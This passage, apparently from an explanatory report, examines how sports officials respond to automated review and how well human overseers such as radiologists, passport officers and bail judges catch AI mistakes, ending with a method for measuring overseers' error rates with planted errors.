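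Almog and colleagues also repeated the comparison for only the six events they observed both with and without review, such as Miami and Cincinnati. The gap between the two sides of the line shrank from 14.5 to 10.2 points, with p = 0.152. The smaller sample makes this estimate less certain, but the drop also means that part of the original gap may reflect differences between tournaments. Leaving out each event in turn gave gaps of 7.7 to 12.5 points, so no single event produced the result.

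Television commentators could already use Hawk-Eye replays to criticise the earlier officials' calls. The comparison therefore estimates what happened when challenges and immediate reversals were added to that scrutiny, and may understate how much officials change when they are checked for the first time.

### Why officials might prefer to call a ball in

Reversing an "in" call usually settles the point, but reversing an "out" call requires the chair umpire to make a second ruling, which the players may also dispute. Almog and colleagues suggest that officials called more balls in to avoid this.

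A simple wish to avoid reversals would not have the same effect. Players and Hawk-Eye together caught 33.8 per cent of mistaken "in" calls but only 21.6 per cent of mistaken "out" calls. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability *p* that a ball landed in, and dislikes all reversals equally. An "in" call has a 0.338(1 − *p*) chance of being wrong and reversed, and an "out" call has a 0.216*p* chance. Calling the ball in is safer only when:

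0.216p > 0.338(1 − p), or p > 0.61

An official who cared only about accuracy would call the ball in whenever *p* was above 0.5. Fear of reversal would therefore push officials towards calling balls out, unless they disliked the reversal of an "out" call at least 1.6 times as much as the reversal of an "in" call. The two correction fractions cover all balls within 100 millimetres and may differ for the closest ones, but they fit the suggestion that officials wanted to avoid the awkward ruling.

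Officials may instead have learned that they were calling too many close balls out. Correcting this would also produce more "in" calls, even if officials did not care which reversals were awkward. But they could not easily have learned it from the reversals, because 61 per cent of those were of "in" calls. An official who counted reversals would have concluded that the crew was calling too many balls in. Almog and colleagues list learning, embarrassment and the disputed ruling as possible causes, but their comparison cannot separate them.

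### Calls after a reversal in the same match

The researchers also looked at how officials responded to reversals during a match, which avoids comparing different years or tournaments. Officials were less likely to call "in" on later balls within 20 millimetres of the line after Hawk-Eye reversed an "in" call, and more likely to after it reversed an "out" call.

Part of this pattern could appear even if officials never adjusted. Matches with review averaged fewer than five balls within 20 millimetres of the line. If Hawk-Eye reverses an "in" call on one of them, the calls up to and including that one must contain at least one "in", so the later calls will tend to look less favourable to "in".

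Comparing calls that Hawk-Eye reversed with calls of the same type that it upheld removes much of this problem, because the official's original call was the same in both cases. After a reversed "in" call, officials moved 6.7 points further towards "out" than after an upheld one (p = 0.078). After a reversed "out" call, they moved 11.5 points further towards "in" than after an upheld one (p = 0.004). The second result is good evidence that officials react to a reversal, but players decide which calls to challenge, so reversed and upheld calls may differ in other ways.

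Officials may react more strongly to a reversed "out" call than to a reversed "in" call, as we would expect if they particularly disliked the disputed ruling, but this is less clear. The response to each additional reversal was 8.9 points larger for "out" calls (p = 0.032) before comparing with upheld calls, but only 4.9 points larger after that comparison, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.363).

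### The claim of better accuracy that did not hold up

The best-known result from an earlier version of this research was that review made officials more accurate. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024) reported that their overall mistake rate had fallen by 8 per cent. According to Lee and colleagues, the earlier version also found fewer errors on close calls and attributed the move towards "in" calls to the psychological burden of being overruled.

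The November 2026 version no longer claims an overall improvement. It estimates that the initial error rate within 100 millimetres of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower with review. That is still about 8 per cent of the error rate before review, so the estimate has hardly changed, but it is not statistically significant. The standard error is 0.8 points, and the usual range of two standard errors runs from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 0.5. The unadjusted error rate did fall significantly, from 13.9 to 12.5 per cent, but differences between the two sets of matches could account for some of the fall.

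The same range makes a large "safety net" effect unlikely. If officials had relied on Hawk-Eye to catch their mistakes and stopped concentrating, we would expect their initial calls to have become noticeably worse. The data are compatible with a rise of about half a point in the error rate, but not much more.

The overall figure also combines changes in opposite directions. The table gives the adjusted change in the error rate in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

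| Distance from the line | Serves | Other shots |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 mm | +7.3 (2.1) | −3.1 (3.2) |
| 20 to 100 mm | −1.7 (0.9) | −2.0 (0.9) |
| All balls within 100 mm | 0.0 (0.9) | −2.3 (1.2) |

Officials became slightly more accurate on balls at least 20 millimetres from the line and clearly less accurate on the closest serves. Their error rate on those serves rose by 7.3 percentage points, the same 22.9 per cent increase that Kellogg Insight reported in 2024, so the revision did not change this finding. One explanation is that officials were already watching serves as closely as they could. Greater effort might help with a slower shot that lands somewhere unexpected, but with a serve on the line, officials could do little except change which way they guessed.

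### What review is worth when officials respond

Almog and colleagues show how a tournament deciding whether to buy Hawk-Eye can misjudge its benefit by counting the mistakes officials already make and working out how many the system would correct. This estimate can be wrong because officials may change their calls once the system arrives.

If officials had kept making the same mistakes as before, and review had corrected the same fraction of each kind as it did in practice, 10.20 mistakes would have remained for every 100 balls within 100 millimetres of the line. In the matches with review, the actual number was 9.02.

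| Mistakes per 100 close calls | Mistaken "in" | Mistaken "out" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial calls, without review | 5.61 | 8.28 | 13.88 |
| Left after review if officials had not changed | 3.71 | 6.49 | 10.20 |
| Initial calls, with review | 6.19 | 6.27 | 12.47 |
| Left after review, as observed | 4.10 | 4.92 | 9.02 |

(Some totals differ from the sum of their parts because of rounding.)

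If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the tournament would undervalue the system by ignoring the officials' response. It would expect 3.68 fewer mistakes per 100 close calls, when the observed difference was 4.86. But the response also left 0.39 more mistaken "in" calls, in exchange for 1.57 fewer mistaken "out" calls. Let *w*ᵢₙ and *w*ₒᵤₜ be the harm done by each kind of mistake that remains. The response makes review more valuable only when:

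1.57wₒᵤₜ > 0.39wᵢₙ

This fails once a mistaken "in" call does about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call. Beyond that point, review is worth less than the tournament expected, even though fewer mistakes remain.

How officials respond to being measured can change whether the system is worth buying. Almog and colleagues take a price of $50,000 for one court for a week, the top of a range reported in 2007, and assume 625 close calls, or $80 a call. Suppose an organiser puts the harm from a mistaken "out" call at $400 and from a mistaken "in" call at $4,000. If officials did not change, the system would save about $83 a call, and the organiser should buy it. With the observed response it saves about $74, which is less than it costs, so the organiser should not buy it.

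These figures hold only if correcting a mistake undoes all the harm. That is doubtful for mistaken "out" calls, since a player who was about to win the rally may lose the replay. If a correction left as much harm as the original mistake, review would help only by leading officials to make fewer mistakes.

The calculation uses the unadjusted counts, so it includes a fall in total mistakes that is not statistically significant after adjustment. If mistaken "in" calls instead rose to 6.19 as observed, but mistaken "out" calls fell only enough to keep the initial total at 13.88, about 10.13 mistakes would remain after review, almost the same as if officials had not changed. Review would then be worth less than expected once a mistaken "in" call did about 1.2 times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call, rather than four times. Whether the calculation can ignore the officials' response therefore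 depends heavily on an improvement in accuracy that may not have happened.

### After a reversed call in baseball

Baseball umpires also adjust after a reversal, but the effect seems to fade quickly. Suppose an umpire calls a low pitch a ball, the catcher challenges, and ABS shows that the pitch clipped the bottom of the zone. An umpire who learns from the correction should call more strikes on low pitches for the rest of the game, but has no reason to change calls at the other edges.

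Lee and colleagues tested this with 59,076 pitches from 2026. They compared calls near the same edge in the same game after ABS reversed a call and after it rejected a challenge. After ABS changed a ball to a strike, umpires moved their boundary outwards at that edge (p = 0.014). After it changed a strike to a ball, they seemed to move it inwards, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.145). Calls at the other three edges showed no clear change, and umpires did not become consistently better or worse at telling balls from strikes.

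The pitches before the first reversal in each umpire's next game showed no sign of either adjustment (p = 0.996 and 0.670), though the test could have missed a small lasting effect. This result makes it harder to explain the season's inward shift in the called boundary as the sum of many individual corrections.

Forgetting a correction by the next game may be sensible. An umpire whose boundary is in the right place, with a transition width of 1 inch, will still call strikes on 27 per cent of pitches an inch outside the zone, so one reversal is weak evidence that the boundary is wrong. Reacting to a reversal also does little harm. If the boundary wandered by a standard deviation of half an inch during a game, the transition width would increase by only about 4 per cent, which would be difficult to detect.

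Umpires may also respond to the mere threat of a challenge. According to Almog and colleagues, *Avoiding Being Caught* (Michopoulos, Newberry and colleagues, 2026) shows that uneven pressure from challenges can shift umpires' thresholds within a game. Suppose, for example, that the batting team has no challenges left and the fielding team has two. A mistaken strike call will stand, but the catcher can get a mistaken ball call reversed. An umpire who wants to avoid public reversals therefore has a reason to call more strikes. An analyst comparing umpires would then need to know how many challenges each team had left at each call.

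### Losing skill after working with a machine

Officials in a challenge system still make every initial call, so they keep practising. Umpires may have less reason to judge each pitch carefully when a machine helps them make the call. Cho (2024), in *Essays on Human Capital*, studied umpires who had this help in minor-league trials and later had to work without it.

The trials covered one league from 2021 and another from 2022, and umpires moved between leagues, so some went back to calling pitches unaided. Cho compared changes in these umpires' accuracy with changes among umpires who had never had help, using more than 62,000 professional games from 2017 to 2023. Accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points when umpires had the machine's help, but when they went back to working without it, they did worse than they had before the trials.

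| Umpires who had worked a full season with the machine | Change from their accuracy before the trials, percentage points |
|---|---|
| First game without it | −3.6 |
| Middle of the season | −1.7 |
| End of the season | −1.0 |

Umpires' accuracy fell by an average of 2.0 percentage points after the machine was removed, roughly the gap between a median umpire and one in the bottom 5 per cent. At about 150 called pitches a game, that means three extra mistakes per game. On pitches that were harder to judge, accuracy fell by 3.7 points.

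The best umpires lost the most, 4.7 points, while weaker umpires lost 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Skilled umpires have more to lose, but luck could exaggerate the difference. Some umpires rank near the top partly because they had a good year, and their scores would probably fall afterwards with or without a machine. A fair comparison needs equally high-ranked umpires who never had a machine's help.

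A lack of practice does not seem to explain the whole loss. The minor leagues cancelled their 2020 season because of COVID-19, while the major leagues played a shortened one. In their first month back, minor-league umpires were 0.8 points less accurate relative to major-league umpires, an only marginally significant difference. The 3.6-point loss in the first game after working with the machine is not directly comparable, because a month gives umpires time to recover, but umpires who had worked with the machine were still 1.7 points below their old level at midseason. But the major-league umpires had also missed games, so the comparison may understate the effect of time off.

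Returning umpires might have seen the pitches as accurately as before but kept using the machine's strike zone. MLB was trying different zones during these years, and an umpire who was used to one would appear to make more mistakes when scored against another. The gradual recovery over the season fits this explanation too, since umpires could have been relearning the old zone.

Calls at first base are harder to explain this way. Umpires rotate between positions, and at first base they decide whether a runner reached the base in time, which has nothing to do with the strike zone. When umpires who had worked with the machine were at first base, teams requested about 0.1 more video reviews per game, an increase of 44 per cent. Successful challenges accounted for the entire increase. This suggests the umpires were making more mistakes, but we can't calculate their error rate from the calls that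 teams chose to contest.

Umpires lost less accuracy after shorter periods with the machine. In 2023, the top minor leagues used it for only half of the season's games, and the umpire rotation determined how many games in a row each umpire worked with it. Accuracy was 0.3 points lower after one game with the machine, 1.2 points lower after two and 1.0 points lower after three. The loss does not rise steadily with each game, so the evidence that longer use is worse comes mainly from comparing these short periods with a full season.

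Cho argues that workers in other occupations could lose skills in the same way, and cites the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, to which overreliance on cockpit automation contributed. An accident investigation can show that a crew flew badly, but not how well the same pilots would have flown if they had used the automation less. Measuring the loss requires a record of their unaided performance from before they started using it. Cho had such a record for umpires because cameras were already tracking every pitch.

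## Whether accurate judges make accurate overseers of machines

In MLB's challenge system, an umpire makes a call and a machine may then check it. Many jobs now reverse that order. A passport officer sees a set of similar faces from recognition software, a radiologist sees a program's estimate beside an X-ray, and a programmer reviews code that an AI system wrote. An *overseer* is a person who checks an automated system's output and can accept or override it.

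A radiologist working alone might misjudge 10 per cent of scans. We can infer that the same radiologist would catch 90 per cent of a program's mistakes only if they judge the scans the program gets wrong as accurately as any others, and if seeing the program's answer first does not affect their judgment. Experiments cast doubt on both assumptions, although skilled judges do make better overseers in some tasks.

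### Catching mistakes without spoiling right answers

An overseer can miss a machine's mistake or overrule an answer that was right. Let *r* be the share of cases that the machine gets right, *k* the share of its mistakes that the overseer corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that the overseer spoils. Then:

accuracy of the pair = r(1 − f) + (1 − r)k

The overseer improves on the machine alone only when the corrected mistakes outnumber the spoiled answers:

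(1 − r)k > rf

When a machine is more accurate, its overseer has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to wrongly overrule. The table shows how often an overseer who corrects 60 per cent of the mistakes can overrule a right answer before the machine would do better alone.

| Machine's accuracy | Largest share of right answers the overseer can spoil |
|---|---|
| 73% | 22% |
| 90% | 6.7% |
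| 99% | 0.6% |

Suppose a judge who is right 90 per cent of the time on yes-or-no cases oversees a machine that is right 99 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, in 1,000 cases the judge will disagree with 9 of the machine's 10 mistakes and 99 of its 990 right answers. The machine is right in 92 per cent of these disagreements. A judge who overruled the machine every time they disagreed would raise the number of mistakes from 10 to 100.

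To help, the judge has to pick out the 9 mistakes from the 108 disagreements. The judge must therefore know when their own opinion is better evidence than the machine's output, which people who judge cases alone never have to work out.

### Passport officers and facial examiners

Some of the best evidence that accurate judges also make accurate overseers of machines comes from passport offices, which use face recognition to find people applying under a second name. The software compares the applicant's photograph with those of existing passport holders and lists the most similar faces. An officer then decides whether any of them is the applicant.

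White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, reproduced this task with real Australian passport photographs. The software chose the eight closest faces from a database of more than a million. In half the lists, the researchers replaced one face with an older photograph of the applicant, so passport records supplied the right answer. Each participant had 18 seconds to judge each of 180 lists.

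| Group | Participants | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review applications | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Somebody who answered "no match" every time would have scored 50 per cent, slightly more than the passport officers, without catching a single fraud.

The differences between the groups were similar on tasks without software. Other studies had found that specialist examiners were better than untrained people at comparing two photographs, but that ordinary officers were not. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) found that officers comparing people with their photo ID wrongly accepted 14 per cent of fraudulent photographs, and that officers and students were equally poor at matching faces. In the candidate-list experiment, individual officers'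 scores ranged from 20 to 85 per cent and were unrelated to their years in the job.

When a list contained the applicant, examiners chose the wrong face about 20 percentage points less often than the other groups, but they were just as likely to say that nobody matched. A mistaken "no match" matters most for catching fraud because it lets the application through, while a wrong choice may still prompt an investigation. However, a group of seven examiners is too small to rule out a modest difference in how often they made this error.

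*Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a meta-analysis of X-rays and other scans for broken bones, also suggests that skill at reading scans carries over to reading them with AI. Junior doctors using AI were less accurate than senior doctors using it, after the researchers adjusted for the type of scan (p = 0.005). Without that adjustment, the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.165). The comparison covers all scans, so it does not show which doctors were better at catching the AI's mistakes.

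### Equally accurate readers, unequally swayed

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong. Because of this bias, people who judge the same cases equally well on their own can perform very differently as overseers.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), both with and without AI. On some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. The table shows how often readers correctly rated those scans as normal.

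| Readers | Without AI | With the mistaken AI mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

In a test without AI, the three groups would have scored almost the same on these scans. With AI, the inexperienced readers accepted many of its false alarms, while the very experienced readers rated as many scans normal as before. Each group had only three readers, so one easily swayed person could account for much of the difference.

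Wrong suggestions from a machine can mislead even very experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

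| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed similarly when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but less than half the time. At these rates, inexperienced radiologists would get about 62 per cent of the last 40 mammograms right and very experienced ones about 71 per cent. Accepting every suggestion would get 70 per cent right, so even the most experienced group would do only about one percentage point better.

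The radiologists were responding to a simulated product, so these figures don't show how often a real one would mislead them. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have made them more trusting than the readers in the aneurysm study.

The mammogram table doesn't show how accurate the radiologists were without the suggestion, so we cannot attribute every mistake in the second column to it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with trainee radiologists, has the same problem because it counts every answer that matches an incorrect AI suggestion as automation bias. If 20 per cent of trainees would give that wrong answer anyway, and 50 per cent give it after seeing the suggestion, the suggestion is responsible for only 30 of those 50 percentage points.

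### When the machine leaves people the hardest cases

A person who is not swayed at all by a machine's answers may still miss most of its mistakes, because the cases it gets wrong may also be hard for people. In an invented example, a machine and two judges each get 100 of the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong.

| | Singh | Weber |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes when judging alone | 100 | 100 |
| Machine's mistakes that the judge would also make | 10 | 60 |
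| Machine's mistakes that the judge would notice | 90 | 40 |
| Machine's right answers that the judge would dispute | 90 | 40 |

Singh and Weber have the same overall error rate when judging alone, but on the cases that the machine gets wrong, Singh errs 10 per cent of the time and Weber 60 per cent. If a third expert correctly settled every disagreement between the overseer and the machine, 10 mistakes would remain with Singh as the overseer and 60 with Weber. The error rate on the cases that the machine gets wrong is therefore the one that matters for oversight, provided that the machine's answer does not sway the overseer.

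A machine can make the task left to people harder, as it does in face recognition. In an earlier experiment by Bruce and colleagues, people looked for a face among ten photographs taken on the same day and made mistakes about 30 per cent of the time. In White and colleagues' experiments, untrained people got more than half of the lists produced by face recognition software wrong.

Ageing explains part of the gap, since the two photographs of an adult applicant were almost ten years apart on average. But it can't explain the mistakes people made when the applicant was not in the list. White and colleagues suggest that the software finds more convincing lookalikes than a researcher choosing from a small collection would, because it searches more than a million faces. An officer's error rate on ordinary pairs of photographs would therefore understate how often they make mistakes when checking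 the software's choices.

### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

Overseers may also know something useful that the machine does not and still fail to combine it properly with the machine's answer. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 227 professional radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. The radiologists read X-rays with and without a program's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the program did not use. They estimated the probability that each condition was present and decided whether to recommend treatment or further tests.

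No definitive test exists for most of these conditions, so the researchers used the opinions of five experienced chest radiologists as the reference standard. A condition counted as present if their average estimate of its probability was above 50 per cent. "Accuracy" here means agreement with those experts, so a mistake that all five shared would go unnoticed. The results were similar when the researchers defined the standard in other ways.

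The program was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, their estimates moved about 18 per cent closer to the program's but became no more accurate on average. Clinical history, however, reduced the average distance between their estimates and the experts' verdict by 4 per cent.

Accuracy did not improve on average because losses in some cases cancelled out gains in others. The predictions helped when they showed with high confidence that a condition was absent, but made radiologists less accurate when they were uncertain. They also reduced accuracy when a radiologist had been confident, without AI, that nothing was wrong.

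Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the program's predictions too little weight compared with their own opinion, and they treated the two as independent even though both came largely from the same X-ray. In a simplified form of the researchers' model:

odds after seeing the prediction = odds before × Lᵇ

Here *L* is how many times more likely the program is to make its prediction when the condition is present than when it is absent. The value of *b* is 1 for a radiologist who gives the prediction its full weight and below 1 for one who gives it too little.

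For example, a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the odds of disease at 1 to 2, or 33 per cent. Across all patients, the program's prediction is three times as likely when the disease is present as when it is absent. But the program bases its prediction on the same shadow, so among patients with such a shadow, the prediction is only 1.2 times as likely when the disease is present.

| How the radiologist uses the prediction | Calculation | Estimated probability |
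|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.5 × 1.2 | 38% |
| As independent evidence, at full weight | 0.5 × 3 | 60% |
| As independent evidence, at too little weight (b = 0.5) | 0.5 × √3 | 46% |

The two mistakes partly offset each other in this example, but the radiologist still overestimates the risk. A radiologist who recommended further tests whenever the estimated risk exceeded 40 per cent would order them here because some evidence was counted twice.

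The program alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. The best possible combination of its prediction with each radiologist's unaided estimate would have been more accurate than 86 per cent of them. The radiologists did not achieve this gain themselves, even though about 60 per cent had used AI tools before, and paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital would do better to give most cases either to the program or to a radiologist who cannot see its predictions.

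### When people and AI do better together

The X-ray results fit a broader pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

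The table gives the average differences in performance, measured in standard deviations. A positive number means that the combination did better.

| Combination compared with | Average difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever was better alone, all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People alone, where people were better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
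| AI alone, where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but when the AI was more accurate than the person, letting the person make the final decision usually gave worse results than using the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it.

In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. On photographs of birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

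The formula for the pair's accuracy implies that the participants corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's mistakes about birds. On hotel reviews, they introduced more mistakes than they corrected. If they corrected 30 per cent of the AI's mistakes, for example, they must have changed about 17 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones.

This is good evidence that people oversee AI better on tasks where they outperform it. It is weaker evidence about individuals because it compares tasks and groups, and the most accurate person on a task may not be the best at knowing when to trust the AI. The systems tested are now several years old. If newer AI outperforms people on more tasks, more overseers will be working on the kind of task where human-AI combinations did worse.

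*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the 74 papers that reported these experiments, and suggests that people might have overseen the AI better if they had been able to learn from their mistakes. Participants typically judged about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

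Combinations of people and AI tended to do better with feedback, but the difference was uncertain. It was clearest when the AI also explained its answers. In those experiments, combinations without feedback did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, while those with feedback did 0.30 better, although the second figure could be due to chance. An explanation may be useful mainly to people who can learn when it is misleading. None of the papers compared otherwise identical conditions with and without feedback, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways.

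### Bail judges with and without an algorithm's advice

Comparing people, machines and combinations of the two is harder in bail courts because of selective labels. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) showed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that a randomised trial can get round part of this problem by measuring whether an algorithm's advice changes judges' error rate, even though the error rate itself remains unknown.

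In a hypothetical experiment, a judge is randomly assigned to see or not see an algorithm's recommendation. The method counts two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who then misses court, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have come to court without it.

| Out of 1,000 defendants | Judge without advice | Judge with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released and came to court | 640 | 620 |
| Released and missed court | 110 | 100 |
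| Had to pay cash bail | 250 | 280 |

We cannot tell how many of the 250 or 280 bail decisions were unnecessary. But because the groups are random, each should contain about the same number of people who would come to court if released. With advice, judges released 20 fewer such people, so they must have demanded bail unnecessarily from 20 more. They also released ten fewer people who missed court, so the advice led to ten more mistakes overall. A court would still want the advice if a missed court date were more than twice as bad as an unnecessary demand for bail.

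In the real trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges received a risk assessment for a random selection of hearings. It was based on the defendant's age and criminal history, and came with a recommendation to demand cash bail or release the defendant without it. The counts below cover 1,891 first arrests and come from an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024).

| | Judge without advice | Judge with advice |
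|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Judge disagreed with the algorithm | 284 (30.1%) | 232 (24.5%) |
| Judge was more lenient | 195 | 162 |
| Judge was stricter | 89 | 70 |

Judges followed the algorithm more often when they saw its advice, but their decisions did not become significantly more accurate. A court that evaluated the system by how often judges accepted its recommendations would have wrongly concluded that decisions had improved.

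No court in the trial let the algorithm decide alone, but the researchers could still put limits on how well it would have done. In the 943 hearings without advice, the judge was more lenient than the algorithm in 195 and stricter in 89. The defendant's behaviour showed who was right in the 195, but not in the 89. If 40 of the 195 defendants had missed court, the judge would have made 40 mistakes in those hearings and the algorithm 155. Even if the algorithm had been right in all of the other 89, it would still have made more mistakes than the judge, 155 to 129.

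Using the actual outcomes, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the algorithm alone would have performed worse than the judges, largely because it recommended cash bail unnecessarily. They describe these results as an illustration of the method because the trial's data were not yet complete. The results also depend on how bad one considers an unnecessary demand for bail compared with a missed court date or a new crime. Still, people who outperform a machine do not always improve when they see its advice, though they usually did in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues collected.

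### What solo accuracy can and cannot predict

Radiologists' accuracy without AI may predict how accurate they will be with it, but not how much it will help them. Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, examined 140 of the radiologists from the X-ray experiment. According to Agarwal and colleagues, neither the radiologists' characteristics nor their accuracy without AI reliably predicted how much AI helped or harmed them.

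If the effect of AI is unrelated to skill, radiologists who are more accurate without AI will usually still be more accurate with it, so a hospital could reasonably prefer them as overseers. But the hospital could not assume that AI would help its weakest radiologists most, or that its strongest could safely ignore AI.

A person's solo accuracy is the best guide to their accuracy as an overseer when they are at least as accurate as the machine and the two make mistakes on different cases. Overseeing is then close to judging the case alone. When the machine is much more accurate, an overseer should accept most of its answers, including many that seem wrong, and the ability to recognise its few real mistakes matters more than overall accuracy.

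The combined accuracy of overseer and machine also becomes a weaker measure of the overseer as the machine improves. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, an overseer who accepts every answer scores 99 per cent, while one who corrects half of the machine's mistakes without changing any correct answers scores 99.5 per cent.

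## How to measure a human overseer's error rate

To find out how many of a machine's mistakes an overseer catches, we need cases where we already know whether the machine was right. Ordinary work provides few known mistakes. If a machine is wrong 2 per cent of the time, somebody has to check about 3,000 outputs to find 60 mistakes, or about 60,000 if it is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time. It usually takes less work to insert known faults, called *planted errors*, among the real cases and see which ones the overseer notices.

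### Setting up the test

Suppose a pharmacy uses an AI system to copy doses from scanned prescriptions into its records, and a pharmacist accepts or changes each entry. A test of the pharmacist has five steps:

1. Define a fault. The pharmacy might count any wrong drug, dose or frequency but ignore a misspelt street name. It should decide this before the test, so that nobody can later dismiss an embarrassing miss as trivial.
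2. Choose a reference standard. Two people could read each original prescription without seeing the AI system's entry, and call the prescriber if they disagree.
3. Mix planted errors with real cases. The pharmacy takes entries it has verified, changes some of them (5 mg to 50 mg, for example), leaves others correct, and scatters both through the normal queue. It must also make sure that no planted error reaches a patient.
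4. Record the pharmacist's first decision, before a colleague checks it or the software reveals that the case was a test.
5. Report two rates. The *miss rate* is the share of faulty entries that the pharmacist accepts, and the *false-override rate* is the share of correct entries that the pharmacist changes.

The pharmacy should also record what the pharmacist changed each entry to. A pharmacist who notices that 50 mg is wrong and replaces it with 15 mg, which is also wrong, has caught the fault but not corrected it.

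Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, ran a test much like this on 14 radiologists at an American hospital, although they were reading mammograms themselves, not checking a machine's answers. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones into the routine workload under fictitious names. Biopsies had confirmed the cancers, and the normal cases had stayed clear for at least two years.

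The radiologists had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were planted. They found out only if they tried to file an abnormal report, and none said they had recognised a planted case beforehand. The hospital's ordinary records would have been a poor substitute, because a patient whose cancer goes unnoticed may leave the clinic and never come back (Wolfe, 2016, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*).

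### When an overseer adds more mistakes than they remove

Suppose a machine gets 20 of 1,000 cases wrong, and its overseer catches 80 per cent of those mistakes but overrides 5 per cent of the correct outputs.

| | Machine was wrong | Machine was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer accepts | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Overseer overrides | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The overseer removes 16 mistakes but adds 49, so the total rises from 20 to 53. To break even, the overseer could override at most 16 of the 980 correct outputs, a false-override rate of about 1.6 per cent.

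Only a quarter of the 65 interventions were justified. A manager who had only the log of overrides would not notice this, because every intervention would look like a prevented mistake.

The break-even rate assumes that both kinds of mistake do equal harm. This overseer is worth having if a machine mistake does more than about three times (49/16) as much harm as a false override, as it might if a false override only leads to a phone call to the prescriber.

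The overseer's results could also improve without the overseer getting better at recognising faults. Langer and colleagues (2024) treat oversight as signal detection, in which the overseer tells faulty outputs from correct ones. Catching 80 per cent of faults while overriding 5 per cent of correct outputs gives a d′ of 2.5. If the usual assumptions of the theory hold, the same person could get any of the results below by changing the threshold for overriding the machine.

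| Faults caught | Correct outputs overridden | Mistakes left in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 53 |
| 60% | 1.3% | 21 |
| 37% | 0.25% | 15 |
| None | None | 20 |

If all mistakes are equally harmful, this overseer does best by catching only 37 per cent of the faults. The original threshold would be best if a missed fault did about 18 times as much harm as a false override. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) builds on Langer and colleagues' idea and similarly finds, in its own model, that a person does better by accepting more of the AI's advice when the AI is more accurate than the person.

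An organisation therefore needs both rates to decide what to do about a poor result. New instructions may correct a misplaced threshold, but an overseer with a low d′ may not be worth having.

### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose an overseer catches all 60 planted errors in a test. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *m*)⁶⁰. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, we set this chance to 5 per cent:

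m = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

If an overseer catches all 60 planted errors, we can rule out a miss rate above about 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but the overseer could still be missing one fault in 25. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of planted errors, so ruling out lower miss rates takes many more of them.

| Miss rate to rule out | Planted errors needed if the overseer misses none |
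|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

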